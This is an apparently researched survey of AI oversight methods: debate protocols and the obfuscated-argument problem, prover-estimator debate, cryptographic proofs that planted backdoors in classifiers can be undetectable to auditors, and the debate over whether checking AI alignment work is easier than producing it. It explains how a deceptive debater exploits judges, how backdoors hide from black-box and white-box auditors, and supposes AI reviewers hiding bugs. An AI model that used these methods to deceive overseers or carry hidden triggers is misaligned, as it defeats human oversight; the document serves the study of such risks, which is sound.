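A judge may be able to decide a long debate correctly after reading only part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure the work of oversight by debate query complexity, the number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must read to reach the right decision.

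Suppose the computation is a circuit of s simple logical operations, or gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads Bob's message, then reads that gate's output and two inputs from Alice's text. Each of these three values is one bit, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total, or about 23 bits for a million gates and about 63 for 10¹⁸.

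No judge can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two next positions, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible debates. If the right answer depends on all n input bits, then 2^ℓ must be larger than n. For an input of a million bits, the judge has to read about 20 bits. Choosing positions at random could reduce that by at most about three.

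Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each input length. In principle, then, a judge needs to read very little to settle any question that efficient debate can settle.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters as an open problem. The number of bits the judge reads is also a poor measure of how hard the judge's task is. Most of the 23 bits in the example specify a location, and the judge's main task is to check one gate. When the disputed step is a lawyer's opinion on a clause, that check could take an afternoon.

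### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Alice could avoid writing the full argument if she expanded only the parts that Bob disputes. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps that an AI system can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full expansion would have a million steps. If Bob disputes one of the original steps, Alice expands only that one and writes 2,000 steps in all. The savings grow quickly with more levels.

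This recursive form of debate works only if Bob knows which step to name. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often keep him from knowing this with an obfuscated argument.

The standard example uses a number that is the product of two large secret primes. Alice and Bob both know that it is composite from the Miller–Rabin test, a fast algorithm that does not reveal a factor, but Alice claims that it is prime. A composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides that range into eight intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of her eight claims is false. To identify it, Bob would have to know which interval contains the smaller prime, and doing this over many rounds would amount to factoring the number.

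If Bob guesses, he has one chance in eight of choosing the right interval. Alice then divides that interval into eight more. His chance of choosing correctly three times in a row is 1/512, and a 617-digit number would take more than 300 rounds. If he chooses wrongly in any round, Alice's remaining claims are true and she wins the debate. Alice can win this way even though she doesn't know where the factor is either.

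Bob can tell the judge that the argument has a flaw he can't find. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge accepts the objection, Bob can defeat true arguments by bluffing, but dismissing it lets obfuscated arguments win. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way for the judge to distinguish the two cases without checking so many steps that the debate no longer saves work.

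Barnes and Christiano don't think the example about primes would itself cause much trouble, since an honest debater could explain that testing for primality is easy and factoring is hard. They worry more about what happened in their experiments, where people debated physics questions before human judges. They had already changed the rules to stop several simpler tricks. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. Cross-examination stopped this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from when the statement was made, which could not know how the debate had gone since. These changes did not stop obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano could construct for every physics question they had been studying.

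In their method, a dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim as support for the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument therefore almost certainly relies on a false claim, but the debater doesn't know which one.

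Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify conclusions whose full supporting argument was exponentially long. They now think that limited debaters can settle essentially only questions in MA, where "yes" answers have a short written proof that a randomised verifier can check. This excludes much of what experts know. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of long experience with similar problems, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

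One possible remedy is to test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she claims to have solved. In the example with prime numbers, Bob could multiply two primes he chose himself, so that he knows the answer, and ask a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor of the product. If she says that no interval does, he has caught her in a lie.

The companion post gives cryptocurrency mining puzzles as a counterexample to the general method. The solver must find an input whose cryptographic hash has a required form, and creating a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A reader also objected that Alice could answer "I don't know" to Bob's test problem. That answer would count against her only if the judge had reason to think the two problems equally hard, and the researchers conceded that they could not yet make this idea precise.

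### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach and no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob is the estimator, whose only task is to say how likely each subclaim is. A revision of July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem. The debate proceeds as follows:

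1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability p that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, which on average is proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, taking into account how they depend on one another.
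4. A trusted random draw marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities. A fixed rule combines the results into an outcome for the larger question, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
5. Alice receives s × a × (outcome − p), and Bob receives the negative of that amount. Here s is the stake for the round, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".
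6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with a larger stake. Bob's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Until the last round, Alice's reward depends on whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his previous one. She has to name the direction of his error, because she earns nothing by saying vaguely that he is wrong.

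Suppose Alice tries the prime trick with eight intervals. Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that the number is composite, so he gives her answer a probability of zero and she gets no opening reward. He knows that exactly one of her eight subclaims is false but can't tell which, so he gives each a probability of 7/8. These probabilities are consistent with the zero he gave her answer, because a number with a factor in one of the intervals is certainly composite.

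Alice now picks a subclaim, which is probably true. If it is, Bob's probability is off by 1/8. If she divides that interval into eight pieces, Bob spreads his doubt of 1/8 across them and doubts each by 1/64. If the piece she picks next is also free of factors, as is likely, his error is now 1/64, and it keeps shrinking by a factor of eight each round.

She can't profit even from these small errors. If she says that 7/8 is too low, she is right in seven cases out of eight and gains 1/8 of the stake. In the remaining case she has picked the false subclaim and loses 7/8 of the stake. On average, the gains and losses cancel. Bob therefore loses nothing by reporting his ignorance accurately, whereas in the earlier form of debate his ignorance made him lose seven times out of eight.

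### Why a suitable estimator exists

Few arguments divide neatly into eight equal intervals, and Bob may not know how likely a flaw is or where it might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed Alice there is still a Bob whose probabilities she cannot exploit much. His probabilities can be inaccurate, as long as they are computationally indistinguishable from the truth to a party with Alice's abilities.

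The proof starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. If Alice has a test that can tell the true answers from answers drawn from these probabilities with an advantage of at least δ, the researchers adjust the probabilities to weaken that test, then look for another. A standard theorem about online gradient descent, a method of step-by-step correction, limits the number of adjustments to about 2^q/δ² when there are q subclaims. Once no such test is left, Alice has no reliable way to say which probabilities are wrong or in which direction.

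Cryptographers use computational indistinguishability to hide a backdoor from an auditor, but in this protocol it stops a deceiver from exploiting gaps in the auditor's knowledge.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't show how to build him. Each adjustment in the proof requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so nobody can run the procedure. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. Bob also needs to query copies of Alice, and the bound on his size includes a factor of at least 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims she makes per round. With eight subclaims, 2^(2q) is already 65,536, so Alice can make only a small, fixed number per round.

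The proof also fixes Alice's strategy before it constructs Bob's. If Alice changes her strategy, Bob may need to change his, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving Bob several training updates after each of Alice's.

### What an honest prover can earn

Bob could use his new freedom against an honest prover by doubting each subclaim of a true argument slightly and concluding that the whole is probably false. The protocol protects Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, for every ε, Bob's probability for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth whenever his probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

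Suppose 20 studies support the claim that a drug works, and the claim stands unless at least five of them are wrong. If all 20 are sound and Bob assigns each a probability of at most ε of being wrong, he expects at most 20ε of them to be wrong. His probability that five or more are wrong is therefore at most 20ε/5, or 4ε, so ρ = 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis that researchers do when they combine many studies, dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

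The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to protect honest provers. With ρ = 4 and a debate of depth 3, the opening reward is at most 1/256. The stakes in the next three rounds are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the stake on the final human judgement is 1.

Suppose the drug works, Alice says so, and Bob falsely gives her answer a probability of only one half. She loses half of the opening reward, or 1/512. In the first round she says that his probability is too low. If Bob then gives honest probabilities for the studies, they will imply that the drug works, and he will be penalized for the contradiction. To stay consistent, he has to understate the probability of at least one study by 1/8 or more. Alice picks that study. If its own supporting argument also has stability 4, Bob needs an error of at least 1/32 to stay consistent in the next round, and at least 1/128 in the round after that.

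| Where Bob's error comes to light | Smallest error he can have at that point | Stake | His smallest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1/2 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| Second round | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/128 |
| Third round | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/128 |
| Human judgement | 1/128 | 1 | 1/128 |

Wherever the error is exposed, Bob loses at least 1/128, four times what he saved at the start. So he does best by telling the truth from the beginning, and Alice then receives the full opening reward. Her guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is only 1/256.

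If Alice sometimes lies, her average reward is at most the fraction of questions she answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η that Bob can reduce by using more computation. If she answers 90% of questions correctly, she receives at most 0.9/256 + η on average. Being honest then earns her less than 1/2,560 more than lying a tenth of the time, on a scale where the last stake is 1. For training to favour honesty, η must be smaller than this difference, and Bob's size grows with 1/η².

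This is still much better than letting Bob pick subclaims at random. With 20 subclaims per round and three rounds, a random search finds a single flaw in about one of every 8,000 (20³) debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^d, and ρ^d is 64 in the drug example.

### True arguments that lose

Only the honest prover's guarantee requires a stable argument. If Alice offers an unstable argument for a false answer, Bob can still keep her reward low. But the honest prover's guarantee doesn't cover true answers that can only be supported by unstable arguments, such as long chains of reasoning in which every step has to be right.

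Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 20 necessary steps, each of which rests on 20 smaller necessary steps, and so on for three rounds. The protocol's stakes are set for ρ = 4, but the proof has ρ = 20, because a single wrong step would invalidate it. Bob gives her true conclusion a probability of zero. To remain consistent, he says that exactly one of the 20 steps is wrong and gives each a 1/20 chance of being the wrong one. In the next round he gives each smaller step a 1/400 chance of being wrong, and in the round after that, 1/8,000. When the human judge confirms the last step, Alice earns 1/8,000, about 3% of what she would have received for a stable argument. She scores almost as badly as a liar, even if both debaters know that the proof is correct.

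Setting the stakes for ρ = 20 would restore her guarantee, but the guaranteed payoff would be 1/160,000, and training would again need on the order of 8,000 debates to produce a signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs, in a language such as Lean, for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. That would help with pure mathematics, but less with a software design or a legal argument, where many steps are necessary and few have a formal proof.

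True arguments also lose if Alice cannot answer all of her own subclaims. A model that recognises the right answer from experience, as the physicist does, may be unable to break its knowledge into pieces it can defend one at a time. Barnes and Christiano's complaint about expert intuition therefore still applies, although now a true answer earns too little reward instead of a false one winning.

An unstable argument can become stable if each claim has enough independent supporting evidence, because a vote among many pieces of evidence can still be correct despite a few errors. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Twenty drug studies that rely on the same faulty data could all be wrong, and a deceiver who gets to choose the evidence has an incentive to look for such a set. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses voting for stability needs independence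 for safety as well, and has to establish it by other means.

All these guarantees concern averages over many questions. The judge's payoff on any one debate is only loosely related to who was right, so a developer can use the protocol to train a model but not to certify a particular answer. An Alice who lies on one question in a million gives up about a millionth of her 1/256. For Bob to make that lie unprofitable, η would have to be below roughly 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the factor 1/η² in the bound on his size would exceed 6 × 10¹⁶. Debate therefore puts much more pressure on a model that lies often than on one that lies rarely, and none on a model that answers every debate question truthfully while pursuing a hidden aim elsewhere.

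## The case for the deceiver: hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

Proof systems and debates check claims. A model with a backdoor can pass every such check by making only true claims until someone enters the trigger. To rule out a backdoor, an auditor has to examine the model itself, and the obvious first step is to test it on many inputs.

### Why spot checks fail

Random tests are good at finding common faults. If a model fails on 1% of inputs, the chance that a thousand random tests all miss the fault is about 4 in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, an auditor who sees N random tests pass can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N.

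After a billion tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below three in a billion, but a deceiver can easily misbehave less often than that. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 64 bits of its input match a secret pattern. There are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a billion random tests have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of finding the trigger. Trying every pattern at a billion tests per second would take 585 years.

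A million machines working in parallel could finish in about five hours, but the deceiver can make the pattern longer. At 128 bits, the same machines would need about 10¹⁶ years. Realistic test data don't help either, because the deceiver can pick a pattern that ordinary inputs almost never contain.

If a model compares its input with a stored pattern, an auditor with white-box access can read the pattern instead of guessing it. An auditor with black-box access might hope that well-designed tests would work better than random ones. Cryptographers have worked out when a deceiver can defeat each approach.

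### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor relative to an honest training procedure, Train, which learns from a source of labelled data and returns a classifier that answers 1 or −1. The deceiver has two efficient algorithms:

- **Backdoor** takes the place of Train. It returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes any input x and the key. It returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance of x that gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

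In the loan example, x might be an application that the bank's model rejects, and x′ the same application with a few digits changed.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data source, the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns. The definition has black-box and white-box versions, depending on the auditor's access to the classifier.

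This standard is demanding because an efficient test can estimate a classifier's accuracy, and so would detect a backdoor that noticeably lowered it. For the same reason, triggers must be extremely rare in ordinary data. The definition compares two sources of models and does not label any single model as good or bad.

Undetectable backdoors also make it hard to certify that a model is robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate alterations that make a model answer wrongly. Suppose researchers invent a training method whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. If that method admits an undetectable backdoor, a deceiver can produce classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example. Any efficient test that approved the robust classifiers would almost always approve these too.

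### A backdoor in any classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is undetectable to an auditor with black-box access.

The proof relies on digital signatures. A phone manufacturer, for example, signs each software update with a private key, and the phone checks the signature with a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature, but producing a valid one without the private key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signatures on other messages. Cryptographers proved decades ago that one-way functions are enough to build such schemes.

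The backdoored classifier in the theorem gives the same answer as the original on every input that does not contain a valid signature. If an efficient auditor found an input on which the two classifiers differ, that input would contain a valid signature, and the auditor would have forged it without the private key. Since forgery is infeasible, the auditor almost certainly gets the same answers it would get from the original, so it can't reliably tell which classifier it is testing.

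The argument applies equally to random inputs, inputs that an expert selects, and inputs that an AI system designs after studying earlier answers. It also applies in part to an auditor with white-box access. That auditor may notice that the classifier checks signatures and conclude that it has a backdoor, but still can't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. The same is true for an auditor of the program that contains the product of two secret primes.

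Goldwasser and colleagues call this backdoor non-replicable, because seeing it in use does not help anyone else use it. A customer who buys an altered loan application cannot work out how to alter a friend's, since each signature is valid for only one message. The firm could sell its service many times without revealing the key.

### Backdoors that stay hidden from a reader of the weights

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The method uses a network with one hidden layer, and the weights leading into that layer are drawn at random from a bell curve. Training adjusts only the final layer, which determines how much each hidden unit counts towards the answer.

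Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a deceiver can plant a backdoor by running the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampering only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, even a white-box auditor can't feasibly detect the backdoor.

Backdoors are linked to lattices through the problem of telling two sources of random points apart. Points from the first source follow an ordinary bell curve in every direction. Points from the second do too, except along one secret direction, where they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers that cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In 2021 Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that an efficient method for telling such sources apart would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vectors in every lattice.

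The stack of pancakes is easy to overlook because its layers can be very close together. If the secret direction involves 1,000 coordinates, they can be as little as 1/63 of a standard deviation apart, and an auditor who looked along a direction just one degree off would see a smooth bell curve. Some existing backdoor detectors search for directions in which the data have an unusual spread, but they would also miss the stack, because it is about as wide as an ordinary bell curve.

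The proof is a reduction, meaning that it turns any successful detector into a solution to the hard problem. Suppose an efficient detector could tell backdoored classifiers from honest ones with an advantage of 0.1. Someone with a batch of random points from an unknown source could then do the following:

1. Run the honest training algorithm with the points as the hidden layer's weights.
2. Give the finished classifier to the detector.
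3. Answer "pancakes" if the detector reports a backdoor and "bell curve" if it does not.

The classifier is exactly what an honest trainer would have produced if the points come from a bell curve, and exactly what the deceiver would have produced if they come from the pancakes. The detector's advantage of 0.1 in telling the two classifiers apart is therefore also an advantage of 0.1 in telling the two sources of points apart. Training is efficient, so the whole procedure is too, and it would solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

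If the lattice assumption holds, the reduction applies to every detector that runs in polynomial time, however it works and even if nobody has invented it yet. Many researchers have shown only that a backdoor can evade certain existing tools, and someone else has then built a better tool.

Proofs of correct computation do not solve the problem by themselves. A deceptive trainer could run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, give a valid interactive proof that it did so, and still plant this backdoor through its choice of random numbers. To exclude the backdoor, the auditor would also need to supply those numbers or verify that they came from a fair source.

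Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box backdoor for one-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Its security depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to determine whether a randomly connected set of points contains a hidden group whose members are all connected to each other. This guarantee is weaker because an efficient test's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*).

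The random-feature backdoor also lacks the protection against copying that signatures give. Its owner changes every input in the same way, so anyone who sees one loan application before and after the change can use the backdoor too.

### What the key is worth

Even an undetectable backdoor gives its owner no advantage if outsiders can change the model's answers just as easily without the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa propose a measure of this advantage, called backdoor strength, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. It compares what the owner can do with the key to the best that an efficient outsider can do with a full description of the model. A strength above 1 means that the owner can use the key to do something no efficient outsider can match.

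Bogdanov and colleagues report that the random-feature backdoor from 2022 has a strength below 1, a finding they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The theorem about detection is still correct, but the firm in the loan example would be selling a service that customers could get elsewhere.

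Honest random-feature models must be about as vulnerable to the outsider's method as backdoored ones. If the method worked noticeably better on backdoored models, it would serve as a detector, and the theorem rules out efficient detectors. The bank's main problem with these models is that anyone can manipulate them, whether or not the trainer was honest.

Only the holder of the private key can efficiently find an input on which a classifier with the signature backdoor behaves differently from the original. The original classifier may still have adversarial examples of its own.

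### Deep networks and auditors with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deep networks that even an auditor with unlimited computing power can barely detect. They place three constraints on the network:

- The first layer multiplies n input numbers by a fixed random matrix and passes on only m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The matrix entries come from a bell curve, and training leaves them unchanged.
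- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by very much. They can otherwise be of any depth and can change freely during training.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 255.

This backdoor doesn't flip a classifier's answer. It produces collisions, pairs of different inputs that lead to almost the same output. Given any input x, the owner can use the key to find a colliding partner x′. For example, the owner might alter a picture substantially while an image-matching system continued to treat it as the original. For collisions, backdoor strength is

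strength = (smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance that the key produces).

If the best outsider can find two inputs whose outputs are 0.1 apart, and the key always brings outputs within 0.001 of each other, the strength is 100.

The backdoor is hard to detect because honest networks also contain collisions, which are pairs of inputs that the first layer maps very close together. Collisions are almost inevitable because the layer compresses a huge number of possible inputs into a smaller space. An honest trainer doesn't know where they are, but the deceiver knows how to find one for every input. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the same collisions by trying all possibilities, but finding them wouldn't distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one.

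The deceiver does leave one faint trace. Let N(A) be the number of possible keys for a first-layer matrix A. The deceiver is slightly more likely than an honest trainer to end up with a matrix that has many keys:

(probability density of A from the deceiver) = (probability density of A from an honest trainer) × N(A) / (average of N).

If every matrix had the same number of keys, the last factor would always be 1 and the two sources would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of keys varies little from one matrix to another. When m is large, the variance of this number divided by the square of its average is at most about m/n, up to a logarithmic factor. So no test of any kind can have an advantage greater than order √(m/n), again up to a logarithmic factor.

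For a network that compresses n = 1,000,000 input numbers to m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 0.032. If we ignore the constants and the logarithmic factor, an auditor who starts with even odds would be right at most 51.6% of the time, however many computers it had.

This limit is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as fast as √(m/n). Bogdanov and colleagues describe a fast test with an advantage of that order, which adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights and checks whether the total is slightly low. For a network that compresses a million numbers to a thousand, the test's advantage would be about 0.009. That is almost useless to a bank with one loan model, but an auditor who received about 22,000 independently trained models, either all with backdoors or all without, could use the test to tell which 95% of the time.

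### Why an outsider still can't use the backdoor

Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could barely tell the two kinds of network apart, but anyone with that much power could find collisions without the key. The key is useful only because outsiders have limited computing power, so this part of the result again depends on lattice problems being hard.

The argument assumes that an efficient outsider can find a collision in the whole network. The later layers cannot bring distant points close together, so the first layer must already have mapped the two inputs close together. Subtracting one input from the other gives a list of small whole numbers that the random matrix maps to almost zero. Earlier work in cryptography shows that an efficient method for finding such lists would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

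That earlier work concerns honest random matrices, while the outsider is attacking a backdoored one. Its result still applies because the two sources are statistically close. An outsider who succeeded on a fraction p of backdoored matrices would succeed on at least about p² of honest ones, so success on 1% of backdoored matrices would imply success on at least about 0.01% of honest ones. Any non-negligible chance of success on backdoored matrices would therefore imply a non-negligible chance on honest ones, which the hardness assumption rules out.

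The backdoor's guaranteed strength is roughly 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. If a network compresses n = 10,000 numbers to m = 100, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the strength is about 10²⁷ before dividing by the distortion factor. Greater compression increases n/m, which makes the backdoor stronger, and reduces √(m/n), which makes it harder to detect.

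These guarantees apply to large, strongly compressing networks, but the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues tested were much smaller. They trained one on Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, to turn each picture into a list of numbers so that similar items got similar lists. A simple classifier using these lists identified about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network still learned something useful despite the three constraints. Someone with the key could produce pairs of pictures whose outputs were orders of magnitude closer than those of other pictures in the same category.

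But the network compressed 784 pixels to only 256 numbers. At that size, √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the formula for strength, ignoring constants, gives a value below 1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The simple sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate for networks of a given size to future work.

They also compared the key with known algorithms on a single layer with 100 inputs. The key's output was hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best output from three of these algorithms. But to get this result, they planted a much more extreme collision than their theorem allows. An auditor with unlimited computing power could recognise such a layer. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient auditor could, but they have not proved it.

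The backdoor's owner can find a partner for any input but can't choose the network's output. The second constraint also excludes most ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories has to reduce its data to ten numbers at the end, and a layer that compresses this much will map some distant points to the same place.

### Obfuscated models and image classifiers

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to more kinds of model. This technique rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with identical behaviour. The paper proves that any training method admits a white-box undetectable, non-replicable backdoor if the trainer then obfuscates the model in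 this way. The honest trainer has to obfuscate its models too, so the auditor is comparing one obfuscated model with another. The paper describes its constructions as "purely theoretical", and known obfuscation methods are far too slow for real networks.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim white-box undetectability for backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers, including modern ones such as Vision Transformers. The claim assumes that it is hard to detect a slight excess of variance along a hidden direction that involves few coordinates. They compare the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such noisy weights. The proof therefore does not rule out that an auditor who knows what normal weights look like could notice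 the noise.

Eggen and colleagues insert a backdoor into an image classifier through directions it has already learned. They conjecture that no efficient test can detect the change, but they do not have a full proof.

| Result | Models it covers | Auditor's access | Why detection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | All classifiers | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
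| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Certain networks with one hidden layer | White-box | Lattice problems are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three constraints | White-box | The two sources are statistically close |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Models that the trainer obfuscates | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with noisy versions | White-box | A hidden direction is hard to detect |

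### Ordinary training and other kinds of model

In all these results, someone deliberately plants the backdoor and keeps the key. None of them shows that ordinary training, where nobody tampers with the random numbers or chooses a trigger, produces this kind of hidden behaviour. We need experiments to find out how closely trained models resemble the cryptographic constructions.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept. In practice, developers usually start with random weights and then train all the layers, which changes the weights where the deceiver hid the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can persist through such training.

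The theorems also concern only detection. They do not rule out that an auditor could disable a backdoor without finding it, or catch a trigger when someone uses it.

White-box undetectability can't hold for every kind of model either. Kalavasis and colleagues consider it unlikely for arbitrary training procedures. For example, if a procedure uses no random numbers, the same data always produce the same weights, so an auditor who has the data can repeat the training, and any difference in the weights will expose the deceiver. Even black-box testing is enough when a model has few possible inputs. A classifier that reads 20 yes-or-no answers has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, and an auditor can try them all.

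## Whether the absence of deception can be checked like an answer

The difference between checking a claim and checking a whole system matters to people who hope to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They would have to judge research they could not have produced themselves. Many expect to manage this because they think verifying work is generally easier than generating it.

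### The argument for delegation

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, is a well-known defender of this view. Its supporters start from everyday examples, such as that reviewing a scientific paper takes less effort than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people who can't program can still tell whether software is useful to them. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research, so AI systems could automate parts of that research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he describes evaluation being easier than generation as "a very general principle".

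The principle that checking is easier than producing has exceptions. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, points out that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is much easier than deciding whether a given scribble is your signature. A member of his audience replied that digital signatures are easier to check than to forge. Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues more cautiously that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. For example, another team can rerun an experiment to check its result, which isn't possible for an argument about how future systems will behave.

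### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that complexity theory supports this principle less than people think. If P ≠ NP, some answers are harder to find than to check. But NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't show how common such questions are.

His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker outputs "halts", and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". Either output would be wrong for this program.

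Defenders of delegation reply that nobody has to judge every possible program. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject any that doesn't obviously do so and ask for a clearer one. The contractor can then send a loop that counts down from 100, or attach a proof that the program halts. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato argue that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone has supplied.

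A customer who rejects every program they can't confirm is free of deception preserves soundness but gives up completeness. This does little harm as long as the contractor can easily write a clearer program.

The defenders also argue that the only programs that matter are those someone actually produces. They would be more worried by real software with a vulnerability that remained hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out. One of them looked at entries in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. He reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them.

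### Flaws that nobody notices

Reviewers can only reject work that seems doubtful to them. They will ask for an explanation of code they can't follow, but they will approve code they wrongly believe they understand.

Wentworth thinks people constantly overlook flaws in the things they buy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the carpet, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that customers don't notice. He expects alignment research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way, because the people who commission it don't know what to look for.

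He acknowledges that his claim about household goods would be expensive to test. One reader objected that almost any product could be improved with enough research, and that popular products also contain clever ideas that buyers never notice.

Wentworth also argues that most real problems are outside NP. He can't write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values, so he couldn't check a proof that it was. Another reader replied that this problem isn't hard in the complexity-theory sense, because nobody has stated it precisely enough for any algorithm to solve, however long it runs. More computing power can help with a hard problem but not with an undefined one, and much of alignment research may be undefined in this way.

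The two sides also disagree about what the lack of known counterexamples shows. Wentworth points out that people would mostly miss flaws that are very hard to recognise, so they would see few examples even if such flaws were common. The defenders answer that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and see how the difficulty grows. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can also prove it by carrying out the attack.

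These answers are convincing for flaws that someone has already found. But an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw, while a defender has to search the whole program. The defenders would give this search to other AI systems and have people check each flaw the systems report. This would find many flaws, but people wouldn't know when to stop looking. If programmers fix the bug an AI reviewer reports and the reviewer then reports nothing more, the code may be clean, or the reviewer may be missing the remaining bugs or hiding them.

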